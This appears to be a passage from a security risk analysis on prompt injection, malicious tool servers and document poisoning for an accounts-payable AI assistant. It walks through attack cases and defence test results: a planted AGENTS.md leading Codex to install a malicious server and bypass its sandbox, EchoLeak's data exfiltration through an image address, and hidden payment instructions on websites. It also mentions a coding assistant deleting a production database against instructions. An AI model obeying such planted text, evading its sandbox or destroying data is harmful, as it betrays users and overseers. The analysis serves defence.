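An attack can also begin in one class and end in another. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a text file that the firm found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file was called AGENTS.md, the usual name for instructions that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. It looked like routine engineering guidance, but it led the agent to try to install a software package known to be malicious. Forever's software stopped the agent before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there, though the firm showed that a web page can save such a file to that folder without the user clicking anything.

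Forever then ran the attacker's file in an isolated test machine with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, reports that Codex added an MCP server called "project-tools" to its own settings, and that the command that started this server installed the package. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) says most of those used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. Codex's settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

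The first stage was an indirect prompt injection, and a limit on the agent could have stopped the attack there. If Codex had been unable to change its own settings, the planted file could not have left a server behind. The limit would have to be outside the agent's reach, because Codex was able to bypass its own restrictions in the test. It normally works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can do, but it started a second session with those protections switched off. Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, writes that the planted file contained instructions to do this, whereas KIberblick reports that Codex did it after the sandbox blocked its network access.

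By the second stage, deleting the text file would leave the server entry in place, and the entry runs its command without further instruction to the model. Someone has to find and remove the entry and replace any credentials the agent held. One piece of text caused the problem, but the repair involves the list of approved servers as well as the folder, so supporters of separate classes can also claim the case.

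Forever argues that OpenAI has nothing to patch, because Codex is supposed to follow an AGENTS.md file in the folder where it works. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so this conclusion suits its business, but the argument does point to a problem with the one-flaw view. The planted file arrived in a place reserved for instructions, so even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might have followed it. The mistake was to trust a folder that websites can write to.

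NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows the reverse sequence, in which malicious code leads to a prompt injection. A compromised software library detected that Codex was running and wrote an AGENTS.md file to redirect it.

### False facts and malicious code

In David C's example of prompt injection, which is much like OWASP's résumé with hidden text, a CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate. A candidate who invents a degree could get the same interview, even though the model would have treated the CV as data throughout. The argument does not cover this second CV, or a policy document with a forged approval limit. Parameterised queries have the same gap, because they prevent injection but still return the wrong payment terms for O'Brien if those are what someone entered.

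The fix covers slightly more of this case than the diagnosis does. If the accounting system itself holds any bill above $5,000 for a manager, a forged limit in the policy collection can't release the $8,800 payment. But a clerk may also ask the assistant what the limit is, get a false answer that the clerk has reason to believe, and act on it. In that case there is no tool call to block.

Malicious code also fits the single-flaw account poorly. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that it affected people who installed or updated the extension there during that time, and that an Anthropic employee said the company's official channels were unaffected. Companies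 run editor extensions, like tool servers, because they trust the publisher and the place the program came from. Lowering the assistant's privileges doesn't stop a backdoor in such a program, or a currency converter that secretly logs the sums it receives.

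## The case that these are familiar security failures

A third position in the dispute is that nearly all the ways an AI assistant can go wrong are problems that companies have handled for decades under other names: programs with more permissions than they need, suppliers nobody vetted, stolen access tokens, missing checks on input, and loose control over who may edit records. At least one is about half a century old, since the events in Hardy's paper on the confused deputy took place around 1977. On this view, the manufacturer would need no new rows in its risk register for the accounts-payable assistant and would instead extend the rows it already has for outside software, access rights and the accuracy of its records.

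### Hardy's remedy

Hardy called the paper "a nearly true story" and subtitled it "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, such as a file, that includes permission to use it. Before the incident with the billing file, Hardy had thought capabilities were tidy but unnecessary.

In the textbook fix for Hardy's compiler, a small launcher program running with only the user's rights opens the file for debugging output and passes the open file to the compiler, so the user never gives the compiler a file name. The compiler writes its debugging output to that file and writes its usage statistics through a separate capability that the operators gave it. A user with no right to change the billing file can't open it for output. The compiler needs no check for whose permission applies, because each permission comes attached to its file.

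Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents, which the company expects to "proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates". In the Portuguese invoice example, the clerk's request might give the assistant the right to record one bill from that supplier, up to $10,000, and no other right in the accounting system. A planted instruction to replace the supplier's bank details would fail because the assistant would have no right to change them.

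### Older names for the three risks

Much of this already has entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue of software weaknesses that MITRE maintains. The closest matches are roughly these:

| Risk | Older weakness | Nearest CWE entries | Usual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A trusted program acts for the wrong party, with more rights than the task needs | 441 (confused deputy), 250 (unnecessary privileges) | Fewer rights, tied to the person asking |
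| Tool-server trust | A company runs outside code that nobody checked, or leaves access tokens where others can take them | 829 (functionality from an untrusted source), 494 (code downloaded without an integrity check), 522 (poorly protected credentials) | Vetting, fixed versions, short-lived tokens |
| Corpus poisoning | Someone changes a record without authority, and the system accepts it | 862 (missing authorisation), 345 (insufficient checks that data is authentic) | Limits on editing, a second person's approval, a history of changes |

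Corpus poisoning best fits the description of a familiar security failure. A forged approval limit would mislead a clerk as well as an AI assistant, and in either case an auditor would ask who could edit the document and who signed off the change. The email asking to change a supplier's bank details is also an old fraud. Careful companies phone the supplier on a number they already had, which is worth doing whether a clerk or an assistant read the email.

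There is also some evidence that the flaws people find in tool servers are ordinary. An assessment of OWASP's MCP list cites the training company Practical DevSecOps, which counted more than 30 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP software in January and February 2026. Shell injections made up 43% of them. A shell injection, in which a program pastes input into an operating system command, is closely related to the SQL injection that parameterised queries prevent. The assessment also cites audits, one covering 271 servers, in which the main weakness was neglect, such as abandoned maintenance and outdated versions of the protocol.

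These counts probably overstate how familiar the problem is. Vulnerability catalogues record defects in particular products, usually patchable ones. When a model follows an instruction in an email, the catalogues often have no entry for it, because no line of code is wrong.

In 2024 the CWE's editors added entry 1427, for programs that build a model's prompt from outside text without neutralising it, and classified it as a kind of command injection. This is evidence for both sides, since prompt injection fitted an existing category but needed a new entry. The word "neutralising" also assumes a remedy that, on the NCSC's argument, no one has for a language model.

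### What agencies from five governments advise

The most official support for this position comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

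The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a "separate or standalone discipline". They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and so face most of the same threats. They add that AI risks become harder to separate from other risks as companies build AI into more of their work.

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the accounts-payable assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to gain the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy, and most of the controls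 they list would suit any other software: minimal permissions, a separate identity with its own keys for each agent, an approved list of tools and versions, and a person's approval for consequential steps.

However, the guidance is better evidence about who should manage these risks than about whether the old controls are enough. The agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents, and they expect even strong input controls to mitigate common risks only partially. They also refer readers to OWASP and MITRE's ATLAS for current lists of threats, so they evidently don't regard the new names as redundant. Some of their advice has no real precedent. For example, they want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents, unlike conventional programs, choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

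The agencies offer less guidance on corpus poisoning. When they describe the risks, they use "data poisoning" to mean corrupted training data, and they treat a RAG system mainly as a store of sensitive information that could leak. Elsewhere they recommend retrieval as a way to reduce made-up answers, which works only if the documents are correct.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an assistant that schedules payments. If the old controls worked as well on agents as on other software, the agencies would probably not restrict agents so much more tightly.

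### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. As Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported for The Record, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, suggested that the attackers had come in through one engineer's laptop and found no sign that they had obtained the private keys to its wallets. By 3 November the company was describing a campaign that had lasted months:

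1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs the wallet systems fell for an advertisement that imitated Homebrew, a common installer for Mac software. According to Workbrew's *New age (cost) of endpoint supply chain security* (2026), the security team replaced the computer and changed all the credentials, but the attackers had learned the engineer's job title.
2. A fake recruiter took an engineer through a sham hiring process, and the engineer downloaded a technical test that contained malicious code.
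3. On 20 October, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools as part of reaching two more engineers' computers.
4. From an engineer's computer, they got to a service that authorises wallet transactions and submitted withdrawals.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the third step was new. Segal listed a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and said that "none of it required a model". Segal also proposed conventional remedies, advising staff to run unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer deleted after use) and employers to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a job interview that went wrong.

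The case supports the familiar-failures position fairly well, because a narrower deployment permission might have stopped the theft whatever the AI tool did. But the case is weak evidence about prompt injection, because using a tool "as part of reaching" other computers is as consistent with a stolen login as with a planted instruction. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the company's account is preliminary and doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. Greig reported that Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went, so more detail may be slow to arrive.

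Familiar failures can still be hard to prevent. Binance seems to have followed standard procedure in handling the June break-in, but the attackers were back within months. Segal doubts that companies can train employees to recognise a sham interview, since real coding interviews also ask candidates to download and run things. Even if the AI tool was the only new element, it helped the attackers reach two more computers.

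### The reply: a model is not a fixed program

The main objection to this position is that many older controls assume a component does what its code says. Hardy's compiler always wrote debugging output to whatever file the user named, and a programmer could discover this by reading the code. So it makes sense to review a program, approve a version and block changes to it. Approving a version of a language model gives much less assurance because, even if the model doesn't change, what it does depends on the text it reads, including emails that arrive after the approval.

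The difference also affects the programs that a model calls. The assessment of OWASP's MCP list credits SkillAudit, which examined 101 servers, with the point that existing checklists assume the caller is a person or a deterministic program (one that always does the same thing with the same input). But a tool server now gets requests that a model has put together from everything in its context, including text written by strangers.

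A valid login proves less in these conditions. In a column about the Binance theft for the news site iNews24, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) argued that authentication shows who is acting but not whether the company allowed the task. The manufacturer's accounting server can check that a call comes from the assistant, but it can't check whose words prompted the call.

Defenders of the older controls can reasonably answer that companies have always relied on clerks, whose behaviour also depends on what they read. A clerk can believe a forged email, which is why firms have spending limits and second signatures. It may be better to treat an agent like a new employee than like a program.

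The comparison with a clerk has limits. Before sending an email, an attacker can test hundreds of versions on a copy of a widely sold model, which isn't possible with a particular clerk. An email that succeeds may then work on every company that uses the model. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

Capabilities have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the assistant has the right to record one bill of up to $10,000 from the Portuguese supplier, who is owed $8,800. A planted instruction could still make it record $10,000, an overpayment of $1,200. Fixed code in the repaired compiler determines which permission goes with which file, whereas the assistant's use of its permissions depends on a model that an outsider's text can influence. The capability caps the loss at $1,200, a great improvement on an open-ended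 right to pay, but it doesn't remove the confusion.

### Which controls still work

| Older control | For an AI assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may edit records | Unchanged | A forged policy needs someone with editing rights, whoever reads it later |
| Phone calls to confirm new bank details; approval limits set in the accounting system | Unchanged | Both operate outside the model |
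| Input checks in a tool server's own code | Unchanged | A shell injection works the same way whoever sends the input |
| Replacement of stolen credentials | Unchanged | The thief loses access in either case |
| Minimal permissions | Needs altering | The right level depends on the request and on the other tools in use |
| Supplier vetting | Needs altering | Someone has to read the tool descriptions as well as check the code, and repeat this after changes |
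| Audit logs | Needs altering | A record of the action doesn't show which text led to it |
| Testing before release | Needs altering | Tests cover a sample of possible texts, so they have to continue in use |
| Cleaning input so that it cannot act as a command | Fails as a guarantee | A model has no equivalent of the database's placeholder |
| A valid login as proof of a legitimate request | Fails | The assistant can misuse its own valid login |

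The agencies illustrate the change to permissions with an update agent that is allowed to write anywhere on a company's computers. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the system checks the agent's rights, not the requester's. Tying each request to the requester's rights would prevent this, much as it would have protected Tymshare's billing file. The agencies also want systems to check permissions at every call, since an approval given at start-up may be out of date. But if the assistant needs the right to record bills, a fraudulent bill will still pass that check.

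Logging takes more work than the table suggests. An investigator would want to know what was in the context when the assistant changed the bank details, but saving the whole context produces large, repetitive files that are hard to search. The files may also contain confidential invoices, which then need protection. Replaying the event may not show why the assistant made the change either, because an agent can respond differently to what looks like the same prompt.

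Input cleaning is still useful as a filter because it stops some attacks and makes others harder. But the manufacturer would be mistaken to rate it as highly as it does for database risks. A parameterised query can justify a very low residual risk of SQL injection. If the manufacturer gives a filter on supplier emails the same rating, its risk register will show a risk as nearly closed when it is still open.

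## How much harm prompt injection does in practice

To rate the risk that a planted instruction redirects a payment, the manufacturer needs to estimate how often such attacks happen and what they cost. Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks work on widely used products. Confirmed losses are much harder to find, and specialists disagree about whether this is because defences are good or because there have been few serious attacks.

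### Where planted instructions turn up

Direct injection is the older form of prompt injection. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces two aims of these attacks to work by Perez and Ribeiro in 2022: making the model do a different task and making it reveal its hidden instructions. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), attackers in the cases the firm reviewed from late 2025 most often wanted the hidden instructions, which describe an assistant's role, tools and limits.

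Indirect prompt injection dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could affect a stranger's session. They got Microsoft's Bing Chat to follow instructions in invisible text on a web page the user was viewing. They also named emails, code repositories, images and text that users copy and paste as possible routes for the attack.

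Prompt injections can also arrive through work records. In July 2026, Manifold Security published a demonstration that used hidden text in the description of a proposed code change on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the text could make a developer's AI agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an account from the security company Secure.com, explains that a reviewer reading the description in a browser would not have seen the text.

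Injected instructions last longer in a file or memory that the agent loads every session. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this in 2023, and criminals now use it. Check Point Research describes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attacker pasted hacking instructions into a coding agent's settings file once, and the agent followed them in every later session. The harm was real, but this was direct injection, because the attacker was the agent's own user. The agencies could not have prevented it by securing their own assistants.

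An attacker who wants data also needs a way to get it out. One method is to have the assistant write a link whose web address contains the stolen text, so that the attacker's server receives the text when someone clicks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack of this kind on the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The flaw became known in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. Images are more useful to an attacker than links because a browser loads them without a click.

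### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot that used an image. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

An attacker could exploit EchoLeak by sending one email from any address, without an account at the target company. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link or an attachment, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the researchers' email covered many workplace subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and Teams chats together, so its context could include both the email and confidential documents. The email contained an instruction to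 pick out the most sensitive information in that context and put it in the address of an image.

The text and the data crossed four boundaries on the way:

| Boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to Copilot | A classifier that looks for planted instructions | The email addressed the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Outside email to internal files, within the context | None that kept them apart | The model read both as one text |
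| Copilot's answer to the employee's screen | A filter that removes outside links | It missed a less common way of writing them |
| The employee's browser to the attacker's server | A list of approved sites for images | An approved Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request |

Only the top two rows concern how a language model reads. The other two are familiar web-security mistakes, and fixing either would have stopped this version of the attack. Ravia describes the attack as a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities with an AI vulnerability at the core.

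Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. The repairs were made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in certain situations. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack before the repair. A company with a careful risk treatment plan for Copilot could have turned it off or accepted the risk, but it could not have reduced this part of the risk itself.

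Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production. The data was taken in a researcher's test of a real product, and Microsoft reported no attacks on customers. In the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), a CISA assessment made three days after publication lists exploitation as "none". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the flaw still received high severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores describe how bad an attack could be, so a company that used them as likelihoods in its risk register would be misreading them.

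Copilot had further flaws after the repair. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how an attacker could save instructions in Copilot's memory and send data out through a preview of web content. Microsoft has patched these flaws too. Over the three rounds, the method of sending data out changed from a link to an image to a preview.

### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

OWASP based its 2026 LLM Top 10 on a vote by practitioners and a record of incidents. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs (2026), a software-security company, that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Software classifiers then identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes OWASP's document, the vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents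 one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

The weighting may not be enough to explain why prompt injection ranks first. If each ranking gave ten points for first place, nine for second and so on, prompt injection would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data agreed about sensitive information disclosure, which is second on the list. If it was second in both, it would score 9 and rank above prompt injection. OWASP may have used vote totals rather than ranks, which would change the scores. Invicti also gives another reason for the result, which OWASP calls a "defense effect".

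Infosecurity Magazine quotes the argument that the count of prompt injection exploits in a public database understates the risk, because mature teams put money and effort into defence, so fewer "clean exploits" reach it. Google certainly makes this effort. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes defending the company's office assistant as continuous work, because the problem can't be solved once and left. However, we can't tell from a company's spending on defence how many attacks it repelled, only that it is worried.

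The rival explanation is that few people have seriously tried. A count of successes can't distinguish between the two, because it is the product of the number of attempts and the share that succeed:

- If defences are holding off many attackers, there might be 1,000 attempts a year, of which 0.1% succeed. That makes one incident.
- If attackers are scarce, there might be 10 attempts, of which 10% succeed. That also makes one incident.

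These invented numbers illustrate what is at stake in a risk treatment plan. If a company facing 1,000 attempts a year relaxed its controls and the success rate rose to 10%, it would have 100 incidents. A company facing 10 attempts a year with a 10% success rate already has weak controls, but it has only one incident.

OWASP's explanation also fits its data on harm better than its data on vulnerabilities. If defences work, a database of harm should contain fewer cases. But a vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, and EchoLeak has an entry despite having no known victim. Teams that work hard to defend against a problem also look for flaws, which should produce more entries. SQL injection still appears in the catalogues after more than twenty years of defence.

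Poor record-keeping, rather than either theory, could explain part of the gap. Vendors often fix hosted services such as Copilot without any action by customers, so vendors have less reason to publish an entry. EchoLeak's entry uses CWE-74, the general category for injection, so a search for the newer category specific to AI prompts would miss it. Incidents can also be classified by cause or by outcome. Ravia notes that EchoLeak matches three categories on OWASP's list, though prompt injection fits best. If a classifier labels each incident only by its outcome, a planted instruction that leaks a file is recorded as sensitive information disclosure.

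An earlier OWASP report on agents, covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, gives a different impression. But in one case from that coverage, an automated attacker exploited badly configured software-building systems, and in another, a coding assistant at Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. On the facts given, neither involved a planted instruction. The headline may still be right about the rest, but agent failures clearly include more than prompt injections.

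Misinformation, OWASP's name for false or misleading output from a model, showed the opposite pattern to prompt injection. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. For the accounts-payable assistant, this means there is more public evidence about wrong payments caused by a model's own mistakes than about those caused by attackers.

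### Attempts on the open web

Searches of web pages give better evidence about the number of attempts. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues, none of whom was selling a defence, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection in 1.2 billion pages and other web addresses, then checked the matches, partly by hand. More than half of the matches in the archive were false positives, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

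That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. The study's better-known total of roughly 15,300 isn't suitable for calculating a rate because it includes results from two other search services, which the researchers queried for the same phrases. Check Point Research cites that total, rather than a measurement of its own, as evidence that these attacks have become routine.

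Site operators placed about 81% of the injections in the archive on their own sites. Comments and other user contributions accounted for less than 2%. The most common type was an instruction to produce random numbers, which would spoil an automated copy of the page but steal nothing. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content or reveal whether a visitor was a bot. An operator can be a criminal, so the 81% isn't all harmless, but most of it looks more like a dispute between websites and AI companies than theft. In the researchers' tests, models rarely followed the injected instructions.

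Google did a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, instructions for AI agents to stay away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Its analysts did not see significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a small base, and Google gave no totals. The company expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets.

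Both searches started from known phrases, so they would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague. They also covered web pages rather than email, which is the route that matters most to the manufacturer. The searches are therefore good evidence that crude attacks on the open web were uncommon and mostly minor up to early 2026, but weak evidence about careful attacks on a particular company.

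It also isn't always obvious what to count. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its article on web injections with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article. Because the note is an instruction to a model, a keyword search might well pick it up, even though it is in plain view and meant to protect the reader.

### From an attempted payment to a recorded loss

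Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* is closer to the manufacturer's problem because it concerns payments. In mid-2026 Zscaler, which sells web security, described a site posing as documentation for programming software. Hidden text on the site told AI agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error and directed the payment to the attacker. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that led to similar pages. A separate site imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told AI agents to treat it as the genuine one.

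The pages were live, so these were real attempts. Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in an isolated environment without real money. The agent paid when running on four of them. This was a demonstration, although Zscaler describes it as "measurable real-world impact".

Nobody has shown that an agent outside the test paid. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never in the small amount that the page requested. Even a payment of that amount wouldn't have proved that an agent sent it, because the page showed human visitors the same fraudulent offer. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small sums to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. If so, a company might not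 notice the loss in its accounts, since few people investigate a $3 discrepancy.

The finding changed as others repeated it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". An AI system wrote that summary, and the site carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries would still include a loss that no one has confirmed.

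Check Point Research reported in July 2026 that detections of long malicious inputs had risen roughly fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of what its systems observed, while detections of short ones stayed about level. The firm infers that indirect injection is growing, since instructions hidden in documents and web pages tend to arrive in long inputs. *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), Check Point's promotional page for the report, describes the rise in long malicious inputs as "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

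The inference is plausible, but length is only a rough sign of where an instruction came from. False alarms could also make up much of the total. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless input in 200, that alone would produce a rate of 0.5%, half of the May figure. A constant error rate wouldn't cause a fivefold rise, so something changed between March and May. It could have been the attackers, the customers, the documents customers gave their agents or the detector. Even correct detections are only attempts that a defence noticed, so the detection rate doesn't measure harm.

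EchoLeak, the Azure DevOps finding and ShadowLeak are demonstrations with no publicly confirmed victims. ShadowLeak used an instruction hidden in an email to attack ChatGPT's research agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The Binance theft was a confirmed loss, but it has not been established as a case of prompt injection.

The lack of reported incidents is better evidence about some kinds of harm than others. If an attacker diverts an $8,800 payment, the Portuguese supplier will eventually ask where the money is, and somebody will investigate. Data theft is easier to miss because the owner still has the data. In ShadowLeak, the data left from the AI provider's servers, so a customer's own monitoring might have shown nothing, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. On present evidence, large diverted payments through prompt injection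 are probably still rare, but nobody outside the AI providers is well placed to judge how often data theft succeeds.

### Data that would settle the question

If defences are stopping many attacks, poorly protected assistants should suffer many more successful attacks than well-protected assistants doing similar work, whereas both groups should suffer few if attackers are scarce. OWASP's incident count can't be used to tell which is true because it leaves out companies that had no incidents.

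Email and assistant providers could supply the missing denominator by publishing the number of planted instructions per million messages, with a sample that independent researchers could check for false alarms. They would also need to report how many of those instructions reached a model, how many the model followed and how many led to a completed action. A detection rate like Check Point's covers only the beginning of that sequence.

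To track losses, incident databases could record the cause of each event separately from its outcome, and mark whether the event was an attempt, a researcher's demonstration or a loss to a real victim. They would then list EchoLeak as a planted instruction that exposed data in a demonstration. Insurers and payment-fraud investigators may already have some relevant cases, but to identify them they would have to ask whether an AI assistant had read something from the attacker before it acted.

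To detect silent theft, a company can place decoy records where its assistant will find them, such as a login that no employee has any reason to use, and set an alarm for anyone who tries it. If the alarm went off, the company would know that the record had got out, and might find the message that came before the leak in the assistant's logs. Placing decoys in a few hundred companies, some with strong defences and some with weak ones, would test OWASP's explanation more fairly than another year of public incident reports.

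## Can training or filtering stop planted instructions?

A planted instruction does harm only if the model obeys it, so model developers have good reason to work on the model itself. If the model learned whose instructions to follow, the danger would shrink for every customer at once, whether the text arrived in an email, a tool result or a retrieved document. The developers' own tests showed large improvements during 2026. The main contrary evidence is a 2025 study, co-written by several employees of the same developers, in which attackers adapted to each defence they tried and defeated nearly all of them.

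### How the methods work

The best-known training method is the instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. It ranks the sources of text in a model's context, with the developer first, the user second, and tool results and other outside content last. In training, the model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, and to answer as though any that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction were absent.

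Ranking instructions by sender settles conflicts between them, but a planted instruction in accounts payable may not openly conflict with anything. Suppliers' emails are mostly requests to pay a bill, quote an order number or note a new address, and some suppliers really do change banks. When the clerk asks the assistant to process an invoice, a sentence giving a new account number looks like part of the job. The model would need to know the company's procedure for changing bank details, as well as the sender's rank, to recognize that it should stop.

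StruQ (short for "structured queries"), a 2024 method, is modeled on the database remedy. The application puts trusted instructions and outside data in separate channels, divided by reserved markers, and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. The model is then trained on examples in which the data contains instructions and the correct answer does not follow them. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the planted text, to make the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign is a model trained this way. With both methods, the model learns the separation from examples, and nothing in its construction enforces it the way a database enforces the placeholder.

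Microsoft's spotlighting needs no training. The application marks outside text, for instance by replacing every space with an unusual character or encoding the whole passage, and instructs the model not to follow instructions in marked text. A company can add this to an existing assistant in an afternoon, but it still depends on the model following that instruction.

The remaining method leaves the model unchanged and screens its input with a classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that scores each piece of text for signs of a planted instruction. The application blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail. If the manufacturer received 2,000 supplier emails a week and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have to release 20 by hand every week. Supplier mail is hard to classify because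 so much of it contains genuine instructions.

### What the developers' tests found

OpenAI reports that its models resist direct injection much better than indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's 7 October figures, in which the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect. Read as failure rates, these are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often. OpenAI's previous results showed the same pattern, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The accounts-payable assistant mostly faces indirect injection, since the clerk is not the attacker.

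Anthropic publishes results for several settings. The results in the table come from its system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), as reported in VentureBeat, The Decoder, work by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) and a set of notes called *Prompt Injection Robustness*. In the "computer use" setting, the model operates a screen as a person would.

| Model | Test | Attempts or cases | Attack success rate | Reported by |
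|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, no added safeguards | – | 80.41% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, with safeguards | – | 7.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
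| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, no added safeguards | 148 cases | 0.68% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The browser results are the best support for the developers' case. If every model faced the same 148 cases, as the percentages suggest, Opus 4.6 followed the planted text in 119 of them. Safeguards around the model reduced that to 11. Mythos Preview, with no added safeguards, followed it in one. The drop from 119 to 1 is substantial evidence that training against injection helps, although the two models differ in many ways and that training may not explain all of it.

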